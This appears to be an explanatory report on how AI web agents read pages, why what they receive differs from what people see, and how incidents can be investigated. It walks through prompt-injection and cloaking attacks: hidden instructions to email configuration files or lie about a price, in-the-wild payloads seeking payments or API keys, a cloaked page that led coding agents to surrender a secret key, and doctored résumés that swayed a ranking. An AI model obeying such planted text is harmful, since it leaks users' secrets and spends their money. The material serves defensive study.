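# AI agents that act on web pages: reproducing their behaviour, investigating incidents and confirming their actions

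## What an agent reads when it opens a web page

A web agent is a language model inside a program, called the scaffold, that lets it read web pages and act on them by clicking, typing, buying or sending messages. People use web agents to fill in forms, compare prices, book travel and place orders. The scaffold fetches the page, builds the text or images that the model receives, and carries out the action that the model returns. The model receives only what the scaffold gives it, and anything in that input can influence its choice of action, whether or not a person visiting the same page would have noticed it.

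The agent view is the exact text and images from a page that the scaffold passed to the model at a given step. The human view is what a person sees when they open the same address in an ordinary browser. Any difference between the two is a view difference. These differences matter because people usually judge an agent's conduct from the human view. For example, a user who asks why the agent bought the wrong thing will open the page and may see something the agent never read.

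### From address to action

To open a page, the scaffold, or a browser it controls, requests the content at an address from a server, and the request carries information about who sent it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, studied such signs by building a website that logged each visitor's IP address, the time, the headers that describe the browser and the settings of the encrypted connection, along with clicks, scrolls and mouse movements on the page. A server can use these traits to try to tell agents from people and respond to them differently, which is called cloaking.

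Websites can have harmless reasons for sending agents different content from what people see. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes a service from the network company Cloudflare that gives agents a page as lightly formatted text, which takes less processing to read. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard headers in which an agent would declare its identity, the person it represents and its purpose, so that servers could send it content made for machines.

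The server usually sends HTML, the markup that describes a page, along with scripts. A browser runs the scripts, which may load prices or reviews after the first response has arrived. It builds the result into the DOM, a tree of all the page's elements, including those it does not display. It then derives a smaller tree from the DOM, the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference entry for web developers, lists four properties for each object in that tree: a name, a description, a role (button, list item) and a state (ticked, collapsed). The browser also paints the page as pixels, which sighted people see.

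Some agents skip most of this. Anthropic offers developers a tool that gives its Claude models the text of a page. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the September 2025 and February 2026 versions, lists pages that scripts build in the browser as unsupported. The tool may also return a stored copy older than the current page.

Even when a page loads completely, the model seldom receives all of it. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the HTML pages in WorkArena, a set of test tasks on workplace software. Scaffolds therefore shorten pages, and *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes several methods. Some scaffolds score each element for relevance to the task and keep the best, some delete certain kinds of markup by fixed rule, and others have a language model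 pick out the lines worth keeping. Anthropic's tool can truncate a page at a set length, and its February 2026 version lets the model write code that filters the page before the text enters the model's input. As a result, a sentence about delivery charges can be removed before the model that places the order reads the page.

The remaining page content goes into the model's input together with the user's request, the scaffold's standing instructions and often a record of earlier steps. The model then returns an action. OpenAI's list of actions for its computer-use tool includes click, scroll, type, drag, wait and take a screenshot. The scaffold performs the action, reads the page again and sends the model the new view.

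This is the observe-decide-act loop, and the large AI companies document it in much the same way. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, the developer keeps sending back the updated screen until the model requests no more actions. In Google's version, the developer sends the user's request with a screenshot and receives a suggested interface action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the repeated part the "agent loop". Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools both let the model return several actions in one batch, so the model chooses the later actions using a view that the scaffold captured before the earlier ones ran.

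### Text, accessibility tree and screenshot

Text taken from the HTML or the DOM includes more than the other two readings. It can contain elements the designer hid, programmers' comments and material far below the visible part of the page, but it does not show how the page looks. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent confined to the DOM may misread a page whose meaning is in its images or advertisements. Styling and a script can also turn a generic container into a working button that still looks like a container in the markup, according to *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More.

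The accessibility tree is far shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that makes such an agent, shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes over 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the tree. *Snapshots*, part of the manual for the browser-control tool Playwright, shows what a model receives: an indented list with entries such as a heading, a checkbox and the words "Buy groceries", most with a short reference code. To click on an element, the model returns its code, which expires when the page changes.

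The tree leaves out most of the information about colour, size and nearness that people use to work out what matters on a page. It also depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled their controls, and Vardanyan reports unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. If the tree does not show which of several stacked elements is on top, an agent may click a button behind an open dialog.

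The accessibility tree can include content that is not on the screen and leave out content that is, as shown in *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. The table below lists W3C's cases and one from Vardanyan, which concerns the canvas, a surface on which a web application draws its own picture.

| Content | Visible to a person | In the accessibility tree | In the HTML |
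|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heading switched off with "display: none" | No | No | Yes |
| Switched-off heading that labels another element | No | Indirectly, as the other element's name | Yes |
| Heading positioned far outside the screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heading marked "aria-hidden" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cells of a spreadsheet drawn on a canvas | Yes | No | No |

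Labelling can give an element a name that differs from its visible text. In W3C's example, a person reads the heading "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules", but in the accessibility tree the same heading is named "ACT rules", which comes from a hidden element. The two texts mean the same thing here, but the labelling mechanism doesn't require them to.

Hiding text on a web page is an ordinary practice and mostly benign, so text that reaches an agent but not a sighted reader is not proof of an attack. For example, web.dev's lesson *Hiding and updating content* teaches developers to add text for screen reader users by placing it off-screen. The `aria-hidden` attribute has the opposite effect. According to MDN's *ARIA*, it hides an element from assistive software only, whereas `display: none` also hides it from the screen.

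A screenshot comes closest to the human view. It adds little that a person would not see, apart from marks that the scaffold draws (Vardanyan describes scaffolds that put numbered boxes around everything clickable). The model gets nothing below the visible part of the page until the agent scrolls, and it gets no sound or continuous motion. A screenshot also doesn't show what a button does. Small, crowded targets, such as the days in a calendar, are hard to click accurately. Kulikowski and More warn that image analysis may discard controls smaller than 8 square pixels, or controls under a transparent layer that a person can see through.

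Modern agents therefore combine different ways of reading a page, according to Kulikowski and More, but outsiders have to guess how a closed product combines them. OpenAI told site owners that ChatGPT Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025, used screen-reader labels and roles to interpret pages. Vardanyan tested Atlas that same month and thought its behaviour was consistent with an agent driven by screenshots. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can use labels and screenshots together. No one could reconstruct from either account what the model received at a particular step. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), so outsiders can no longer test it.

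### A notation for the two views

Let S(v, t) be the content, scripts included, that the server returns to visitor v at time t. Let E_a stand for everything the scaffold does to turn that content into model input, and E_h for everything a browser and a pair of eyes do for a person. Then:

agent view: x_a = E_a(S(v_a, t_a))

human view: x_h = E_h(S(v_h, t_h))

The agent's action is not a fixed function of its view. Language models commonly produce their output by sampling, so the action y is a draw from a probability distribution:

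y ~ P_m(y | x_a, I)

Here m is the model version, and I is the rest of the model's input: the user's request, the scaffold's standing instructions and any record of earlier steps.

Enomoto and colleagues use a similar formulation. An observation function turns the state of the website into an observation, and the model samples an action given its instructions, the current observation and the history. Their website changes only when the agent acts on it and is the same for every visitor, which is a fair simplification for a benchmark. But a live shop changes its prices whether or not the agent acts, and may show different visitors different prices, so S here depends on the visitor and on clock time.

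### Five ways to reach a different decision

In an invented example, Marta asks an agent to buy "a cheap, reliable kettle" from a certain shop. If she opened the page herself, she would choose kettle A at €32 over kettle B at €36, but the agent buys B. Any of the following could be the reason.

1. Visitor: S(v_a, t) differs from S(v_h, t). Marta is logged in and gets a member's price. Her agent runs in a remote browser without her login, and the server sends it a page with A at €38.
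2. Extraction: E_a differs from E_h. Both receive the same file. Its text gives A's old price of €38, and a banner inside the product photo gives today's €32. The agent reads the accessibility tree, which does not contain the words in the photo.
3. Time: t_a differs from t_h. The agent reads the page at 8:55 and finds A at €38. The sale on A starts at 9:00, and Marta looks at noon.
4. Weighing: the content is identical and counts differently. Both views show A at €32, B at €36 and a "Top pick" badge on B. Marta ignores badges. The model gives this one enough weight to make B the likelier choice.
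5. Chance: the same distribution yields a different draw. On exactly this input the model picks A in seven runs out of ten, and this was one of the other three.

Only visitor, extraction and time produce view differences, so a perfect copy of the page would not remove differences caused by weighing or chance. With the seven-to-three split above, two runs on identical input give different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing one agent purchase with one human purchase therefore tells us very little about what caused any difference between them.

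To separate the causes, a researcher has to change one at a time and keep the rest fixed. Sending the model the same stored view many times measures how much its choice varies by chance. Removing only the badge and repeating the runs measures how much the badge affects that choice. Marta can't run either test, because all she has is a receipt for kettle B, which would look much the same in all five cases.

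### Indirect prompt injection

The formula separates the page x_a from the instructions I, but the same model interprets both as input, and a sentence on the page can be worded like an order. In an indirect prompt injection, the model follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In the attacks that Shapira and colleagues study, the user's request is harmless and a third party has put the injected text into a comment, a review or an advertisement. In a direct injection, the harmful instruction comes from the user.

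Prompt injection can work even when the agent and a person see the same content. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post visible content on a public site, where a person might read the same comment and ignore it. In the terms above, that is a difference in weighing. If the text sits off-screen, there is also a difference in extraction, and if the server sends it only to agents, the difference also depends on the visitor. A defence that shows the user exactly what the agent read would therefore expose the hidden text, but the model could still obey the visible comment.

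### What depends on the difference

Three practical questions follow, and a different set of cases bears on each.

Shopping experiments, tests on frozen copies of websites and replay tools (which rerun the steps from a stored record) show which terms of the formula a researcher can hold constant when repeating an agent's run, and how much variation remains.

An investigator trying to explain an incident who opens the address a week later gets S for a different visitor at a different time, and views it as a person would. The cases of hidden text, cloaking and actual incident inquiries show which records would be needed to recover x_a, what the agent read.

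When an agent pauses for confirmation, its user may be judging the page as people see it, or only the agent's summary. Work on changing pages, human supervision and the design of confirmation requests shows when the user's approval covers the action the agent then takes.

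## Text that reaches the agent but not the reader

Adrian Saxton, in *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026), describes a test he ran on 15 September 2026 against his home multi-agent system. He put up a mock council page about bin collections. A person reading it learns that the annual subscription costs £52 and a second bin £40, and that collections are on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden from people and one in a visible note. An assistant that followed them all would write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

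Four of the six instructions reached the model. Saxton's system used text extraction, in which a program reads the HTML and keeps only the text nodes, the parts of a page that hold ordinary wording. The program doesn't apply the page's styling, so along with the visible note it kept a block that was set not to display, one with white text on a white background and one that measured a single pixel. It dropped an HTML comment and an image's alt text (the description that screen readers speak) because neither is a text node. Their format alone kept those two instructions out, since the program had no check for instructions.

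A scaffold that read the page another way would have received a different selection of text. In the table below, the extracted-text column is Saxton's result, and the other columns follow from how browsers build the accessibility tree and paint the page.

| Where the instruction was | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No | No |
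| Block switched off with "display: none" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alt text of an image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run configured like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and acted on none of them. He then looked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one page, one home system and some very blunt instructions, and Saxton names no model version. He doesn't rely on the model to refuse, because "a refusal the model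 chooses is a behaviour, not a control", and uses a separate program as his safeguard. Once any part of his system has read a web page, that program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run.

### How common such text is

Two reports published in the same week of April 2026 describe searches of the public web for instructions like these. Google's security teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each, for well-known injection phrases. They then used a Gemini model to check whether each match fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed the remaining matches. These later stages were needed because most of the first matches came from articles and papers that explain prompt injection.

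Google sorted the remaining texts by purpose. Some were pranks, such as an invisible request that agents change their tone. Others were meant to guide summaries, promote the site's business, or keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious texts were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were few and mostly crude, and Google thought individual site owners were experimenting or joking. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

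The other report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, presents ten verified cases that he and his colleagues found by searching live sites for four trigger phrases. The most serious were attempts to obtain a $5,000 PayPal payment, delete files and steal API keys, which are passwords for software services. Four of the ten texts were in HTML comments, one was in the page's metadata, four were hidden by styling, and one was in plain view. Under the rule Saxton describes, a text extractor would have dropped the five in comments and metadata and passed on the rest. Sewani doesn't say how many pages the search covered, so his ten cases don't show how common such texts are.

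He also takes the shared wording on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the two reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Several of Sewani's cases look more like jokes. They include a request for a poem about corn, a request for the word "cows" in every summary, and a case labelled "AI funnies".

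For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches. Fewer than half were genuine, which left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, all on 285 sites. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the instances, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for under 2%. Many instances were defensive. When the researchers added results from two other search services, they found about 4,000 instances meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify bots, compared with 1,500 meant to manipulate a reputation. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instances. Site owners evidently copy this text from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of an organised attacker.

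A scan of static pages misses a lot. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. A phrase search won't find unusual wording or words inside a picture. An archive holds only what the server sent to the archive's crawler, which may differ from what it sends to an agent. All three studies also count attempts, which have no effect unless an agent obeys them.

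Khodayari and colleagues tested how often that happens in 5,200 controlled trials, in which 13 models summarised pages containing such text. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% in formats that kept the page's structure. Plain text is riskier because it lacks the markup that shows where a passage came from. In Saxton's test, too, the hidden instructions looked no different from the collection days in the text the agent received.

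Some recent attempts are criminal. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found two live campaigns that used hidden text and tested them on 26 models in a sandbox. One site imitated software documentation and told agents to buy a $3 licence key. Four models, including versions of Llama and Gemini, paid. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency service. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified it as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real site.

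Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, distinguishes six types of attack on web agents, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* lists with their targets. Hidden text is a form of content injection, which exploits the difference between what people perceive and what programs parse. Semantic manipulation uses loaded or authoritative wording to distort an agent's reasoning. Cognitive state traps poison its memory, and behavioural control traps take over its actions. Systemic traps target whole networks of agents, and human-in-the-loop traps use a compromised agent's output to mislead or tire its supervisor. Five of Saxton's instructions fit content injection easily. His visible note fits it badly because people could see it too, although it reached the model in the same form as the others.

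### Low-contrast text in phone applications

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, studied text that appears in a screenshot but that people overlook. They added misleading text and a decoy button to 13 phone apps, including note-taking, navigation and calendar apps. They then gave agents 546 tasks and counted how often each agent chose the decoy.

In the static test, the researchers altered the agent view directly and looked only at the agent's first action. Agents chose the decoy in 77.4% of tasks. In the dynamic test, the agents operated the modified applications on phones or emulators for up to five steps. Each task ran three times, and the agent counted as misled if it tapped the decoy in at least two runs. Agents were misled in 67.2% of tasks. Among agents that read screenshots, the rate fell mainly because they failed to pick up the added text once it was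 part of a running application.

Both figures are averages over five agent frameworks and three models: Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and the small Gemma 4 E4B IT. Stronger models may do better, but extra reasoning made the results worse in this study. Li and colleagues ran one framework with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and raising the model's reasoning setting from minimal to high increased the dynamic rate from 43.3% to 79.1% on tasks that the applications supported. They suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep treating the planted text as evidence.

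These rates are far above the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues measured, and the difference in effort put into the wording probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues chose their wording by trying it on agents with sample tasks from the same applications, and kept other tasks for the evaluation. Most of the text found in the web scans so far is copied from a template that nobody tuned, so the scans are a poor guide to how agents would handle a determined attacker.

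Li and colleagues also tested whether people notice the text. They recruited 195 people, of whom 186 answered a questionnaire about screenshots and nine used the modified application on their own phones. Nobody in either group noticed the low-contrast text unprompted. On first viewing, 88.7% of the questionnaire group reported nothing abnormal, and the rest mentioned other things, such as a missing back button. Even after the researchers told this group where to look, 37.1% couldn't see the text, and about 21.5% could make it out only by brightening or enlarging the picture. Of the nine people who used the application, two could faintly see the text once they were told where to look. This is good evidence that people miss such text when they have no reason to look for it, although the questionnaire showed only one application.

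Li and colleagues tested no web pages, so their percentages don't carry over to the web. Their method that relies on the part of a phone's screen covered by the front camera doesn't carry over either. The low-contrast text does, because a web page can also contain pale lettering that a screenshot captures. The tiny labelled controls that the researchers used against agents that read text descriptions of the screen also carry over, because a browser's accessibility tree contains the same kind of label. A site's owner has as much control over the page as an application's publisher has over the application, but a stranger who can only post a comment has much less.

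### A definition of the gap, and a defence

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, gave a formal definition of the difference between the two readings. They treat a page w as a pair (d, r), where d is the DOM and r is the page as the browser displays it. Let vis(w) be the content that a person can perceive and ext(w) the content that a program can extract. The "semantic gap" is everything in the second that is missing from the first:

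Δ(w) = ext(w) \ vis(w)

On ordinary pages this gap is small and useful, and consists of things like accessibility labels. An attacker turns the page w into a page w' that carries a new signal for programs but looks almost the same to people:

d_H(vis(w), vis(w')) ≤ ε

Here d_H measures how different two pages look to a person, and ε is the largest difference that still escapes notice.

On Saxton's page, Δ contains five instructions, three of which reached his model. The gap therefore limits how much hidden text can enter the agent view x_a, and the scaffold's extraction step determines how much does. The definition also treats each piece of content as either perceptible or not, but some participants could see Li and colleagues' text after a hint and others couldn't see it at all. The condition with ε handles such text better because it allows for a visible change that people fail to notice.

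DPAgent, the defence that Shi and colleagues built on this definition, is a program that sits between the user and the web. Its purpose is narrower than the definition suggests. It looks for interface designs that push people into giving up personal data, such as cookie banners with consent already ticked, and tries to stop hidden signals from concealing those designs from an AI detector. A filter first classifies a screenshot of the page as original or generated. A prompt then warns the detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about manipulated content, and a further step repairs the deceptive designs the detector finds.

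The filter blocked 212 of 233 wholly generated pages, or 91%. Results were weaker when the researchers altered small areas of real pages. With invisible text added, the detector recognised 47% of the deceptive designs without defences and 63% with both the filter and the prompt. With text hidden in an image's transparency data, it recognised 21% without the defences and 41% with them. When the researchers tuned their changes to evade similar filters in another test, DPAgent's own filter passed 19.6% of the samples, and 8.4% of all samples both passed the filter and misled the detector. The repair step fixed 218 of the 243 designs the detector had correctly identified.

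None of these tests involved an agent that acts on a page for its user, so they don't show whether DPAgent would protect one. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the filter works from screenshots, which don't show instructions in HTML comments or hidden blocks.

### Removing everything invisible

A simpler defence would be to delete everything a person can't see from the page before the model reads it. This would remove most of the text described so far. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their instances in comments, metadata and HTTP headers (the lines of information a server sends ahead of the page), which browsers never display. A scaffold can drop all of those without working out how the page looks. A full version of the rule would remove nine of Sewani's ten cases and five of Saxton's six instructions, leaving the visible ones.

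But much of the semantic gap serves a purpose. Without alt text and off-screen labels, an agent may find only unnamed buttons. The contents of menus, tabs and folded sections are hidden until someone opens them, so an agent that never opened the right one would miss the delivery terms inside. Metadata often gives a product's price in a form that programs can read easily. Some hidden text is meant for the site's own agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, examines how software projects use hidden text to coordinate their agents.

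The rule also needs a test for invisible text, which a program that ignores styling can't apply. The scaffold would have to load the page in a browser, check the position and size of each piece of text, and compare its colour with the background. It would also need a minimum contrast. A high minimum would delete the pale small print in which shops often put their conditions, but a low one would let through text like that of Li and colleagues.

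Screenshot agents already follow this rule in effect, since comments and switched-off blocks never appear in the picture, but low-contrast text can still mislead them. AppAgent, the only framework in Li and colleagues' study that worked purely from screenshots, chose the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks in the dynamic test, depending on the model and the kind of task. The model receives the colour value of every pixel, so it can pick up a slight difference in shade even where a person sees a uniform background. Small models such as Gemma 4 E4B IT often ignored the planted text, perhaps because their image processing had blurred it, so Li and colleagues suggest shrinking or compressing screenshots first. They warn that this may make agents worse at ordinary tasks. It would also blur genuine small print.

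A scaffold could instead keep the hidden text and label it as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found that models comply less when a page keeps its structure, which gives this idea some support. But labels may not be enough. In the phone study, text-reading agents received structured descriptions of the screen and still chose the decoy in 33% to 98% of tasks in the dynamic test. Labels would probably help most against the crude, copied text that makes up most of what the scans found.

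### What a saved copy keeps

An investigator who has only a screenshot of Saxton's page can find just one of its six instructions, the visible note. A saved copy of the page source contains all six. Low-contrast text remains in a full-quality screenshot, where software can reveal it by increasing the contrast, but compressing or shrinking the image may erase it. A person looking through screenshots would probably miss it anyway, as Li and colleagues' participants did.

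The page source can also be incomplete. At least 45% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are not part of the HTML file, so an investigator needs an archive of the server's full response to find them. Text that scripts add in the browser may also be missing from the source.

Even a complete copy of the source shows only what the server sent, not which parts reached the model. Saxton's file contained six instructions, and his model received four of them. Working out which four from the file requires knowing how his scaffold extracted the text. The copy also has to come from the agent's own visit, because a server can send the investigator a different file.

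## Web addresses that return different pages to agents and people

Cloaking is older than AI agents. Spammers used it against search engines by sending a harmless page to the engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, and a scam to people. *The Chameleon Attack* (Elyashar, Uziel and colleagues, 2020) lists four classic types, which it credits to the security researchers Wang and Savage. Repeat cloaking depends on the time of the current visit or earlier ones. User-agent cloaking depends on the browser name declared in the request. Redirection cloaking uses a script to send some visitors to another site, and IP cloaking depends on the visitor's network address. Researchers learned to detect cloaking by fetching an address as a crawler and again as a person, then comparing the results. When cloaking targets agents, the harmless page goes to people.

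### Two demonstrations from 2025

For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), who worked at the software company JFrog, built a mock documentation site. The server sent people ordinary documentation, but when a script recognised an agent, the server sent a page that required a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity. The agent got the real documentation only after it submitted the key, so its user would see a finished task and no sign of a theft. Zychlinski tested the attack on the coding agent Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that it "succeeded in all cases".

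He doesn't say how many times he ran the test. If he ran it once per model, the attack succeeded in all three attempts. An attack that works only 37% of the time would do that about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the test is weak evidence of the true success rate. Still, each of these 2025 models gave up the key at least once. Cloaking clearly helped conceal the attack, but we can't tell whether it also made the models easier to fool, because there was no comparison in which everyone received the malicious page.

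*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two experiments by SPLX, a security company that sells testing for AI systems. Neither used hidden instructions. In one, people who opened a fictional designer's website saw a conventional portfolio, while visitors whose declared browser name belonged to an AI product got a profile full of invented project failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the invented version when describing her.

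The other experiment used five fictional job candidates. For one of them, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI crawlers a résumé with inflated titles and extra leadership claims. Atlas gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors see, as local files, she scored 26 and came last. The switch from web pages to files could also have affected the scores, but the other four candidates scored exactly the same both times, so the altered résumé is the likelier cause. SPLX doesn't report how many times it ran this experiment either.

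Spotting and ignoring planted instructions, as the models in Saxton's bin-collection test did, would not make a model any safer here, because an inflated résumé contains no instructions.

In both cases the experimenters owned the sites. They showed that agent-only pages can work, but not how often anyone uses them on the open web. Zychlinski leaves that question to future research.

### What researchers measured in 2026

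Later measurements mostly concern refusals. On 30 September 2026, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, requested the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs that identified themselves as automated, a simple downloader and a full browser. Both could read the home page at 391 sites, and neither could at 105, or 19%. Another 25 sites served the downloader but refused the browser, and 10 did the opposite.

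The same researchers examined the sites of four large merchants more closely. Three refused the declared programs but opened normally in a person's own browser, which an AI assistant operated with the person present. The researchers sent no undeclared automated requests for comparison, and the browser sessions differed in other ways too, so the results don't show whether the sites refused the programs because they declared themselves.

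Testing only home pages may also understate how often sites block agents. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) visited 2,000 popular sites and found that sites refused standard automated browsers more often after the first page. Replacing the automation software with a version designed to avoid detection largely removed the increase. An agent could therefore read a shop's home page but be blocked from the page for the product it was sent to buy.

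Sakib and colleagues also compared agents with 26 people who browsed some of the same sites. On addresses that both visited, the agents encountered 82% to 87% of the tracking companies that the people did, but about half of the companies the agents recorded did not appear in the people's visits. The comparison measured tracking, not the text on the page. It doesn't show that sites singled out agents, because one agent often accepted cookie banners, and more tracking scripts loaded after it did.

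None of these studies counts pages whose text a site altered to deceive agents. Such pages would be much harder to count than refusals, which usually come with an error code or a challenge page. To tell that a résumé was altered, for example, someone has to compare it with the version people get.

### Ordinary reasons for different pages

Some companies openly sell software that serves separate pages to agents. One is Akamai, which delivers other companies' websites from servers close to their visitors. *Your Website Now Has Two Audiences* (Butcher, 2026) describes how Akamai's software classifies each visitor on arrival and gives AI visitors a version built from the same product data as the human page, but without the navigation, scripts and styling.

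Butcher is promoting Akamai's product, but the problem he describes is real. Many shops first send a nearly empty file, whose scripts then load the prices and descriptions. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI search services between September and November 2026 and found that none read content that appeared only through scripts. If such a site sends everyone the same file, people see a full page but agents get almost nothing. A separate version for agents can bring what they read closer to what people see.

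Serving agents a different page can also introduce errors accidentally. If the agent version leaves out the strikethrough on an old price, the agent gets two prices with no sign of which applies. Butcher warns that when a site keeps stored copies for too long, AI assistants repeat last week's price.

Blocking agents can be just as legitimate. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, as Bandara and colleagues note. Galilee and colleagues, who present Cloudflare's plans, want site owners to choose which agents to admit. A publisher might admit only agents that pay for a licence to its articles.

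Sites also show different pages to different people. *Private Again* (2026), a legal paper, cites a 2012 newspaper investigation which found that Staples.com varied its prices by the customer's inferred location and distance from competing stores. The paper argues that agents will deprive sites of the information such pricing needs, because they hide the customer. This seems only partly right, since an agent in a remote data centre still has a location, though not its user's. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked from Ontario on offers for delivery to New York, 30 of 330 merchants showed prices in Canadian dollars or pounds to the simple downloader, but only 10 did so to the automated browser.

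An agent and its user can also get different pages by chance. A shop comparing two designs assigns each visitor to one of them at random. If the two are equally common, the agent and its user will get different designs half the time, even if the shop doesn't know that one of them is an agent.

### Why neither the agent nor its user can tell

Suppose one server sends page p to everyone, and another sends p to agents and q to people. In the notation introduced earlier, the agent's view is E_a(p) in both cases. The model receives the same input, so its possible outputs have the same probabilities. It cannot tell from that input which server sent the page, however carefully it reasons.

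The agent may still find p suspicious, as it should if p demands a secret key. But an honest server might send the same suspicious page to everyone, for example after a break-in, so the agent's suspicion doesn't establish that people get a different page. Reloading usually won't help, because the agent still has the same traits and gets p again. To discover the difference, the agent needs a copy of q, which the server sends only to visitors it classifies as people.

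The user sees the page returned to people but not the one returned to the agent. Suppose Marta's agent, from the kettle example, rejects kettle A, citing a safety recall on the product page. Marta opens the page, finds no recall notice and concludes that the model made it up. This is an easy conclusion to reach because language models do invent things.

But her visit is weaker evidence than she thinks, because it can't distinguish a notice the model invented from one the server sent only to agents. Suppose she thought beforehand that it was 60% likely that everyone's page carried the notice, 30% likely that the model had invented it and 10% likely that the server had sent it only to agents. If the page didn't change between the agent's visit and hers, the missing notice rules out the first explanation. She would see the same page under either of the other two, so the odds between them stay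 at three to one, and the probability of invention rises to 75% and that of cloaking to 25%.

Marta's percentages are made up, and an investigator would also have to guess because there is no count of deceptive agent-only pages. A record of what the agent received would settle the matter. In the four detailed assessments by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms it could establish before buying. A merchant can object that this record comes from the party whose conduct is in dispute. The researchers suggest that an independent witness could capture the page to show what the merchant displayed at a given time to a given kind of visitor.

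### Comparison fetching

Without such a record, an investigator can request the address as several kinds of visitor at the same time and compare the copies. A careful version has four steps:

1. Request the page several times with the agent's traits and several times from an ordinary browser on a home connection, alternating between the two.
2. Measure how much the copies within each group differ from one another. This is the page's normal variation.
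3. Check whether the two groups differ from each other by more than that.
4. If they do, change one trait at a time (the declared browser, the network address, the login) until the difference disappears.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) loaded the same sites in four browser set-ups and found that 798 sites refused only an automated Chromium browser running without a window. The study then requested those sites again with headers identical to those of the ordinary windowed version, to test whether the browser named in the headers had caused the refusals.

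The second step is meant to prevent false alarms. News sites change by the minute and advertisements change with every load, so a difference between two copies does not by itself prove cloaking. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) addressed this by learning how each site normally varies. The system collected several copies of a page as a search engine would receive it and reduced the words and the page structure to two short fingerprints, which stay similar when pages are similar. A browser extension then checked whether the user's copy fell outside the page's usual range. The system caught 97.1% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of pages that were not cloaked.

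Even an error rate this low can produce more false alarms than correct ones when cloaked pages are rare. If one page in a thousand were cloaked, a scan of 100,000 pages would catch about 97 of the 100 cloaked pages and raise about 300 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be wrong. An alarm is more likely to be right when an investigator checks a single address that they already had reason to suspect.

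Comparing fingerprints of whole pages can also miss small changes. Duan and colleagues were looking for blatantly different content, such as an essay-writing service that hid its true business from Google. Changing a kettle's price from €32 to €38 alters only one number on a page of several hundred words, so the fingerprint may hardly change. To catch that, the investigator has to compare the specific facts the agent relied on, such as the price, the delivery date or the recall notice.

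An investigator who copies the agent's declared name may still get the human page, because the server may check network addresses and the request comes from the investigator's office. Duan and colleagues similarly criticised earlier detection systems for fetching pages from central servers that cloakers could recognise. They put their check in the user's browser so that the request for the human page came from a real user's address. To get the agent's page, the investigator needs to send the request from the agent's real network, which usually means getting help from the company that runs the agent.

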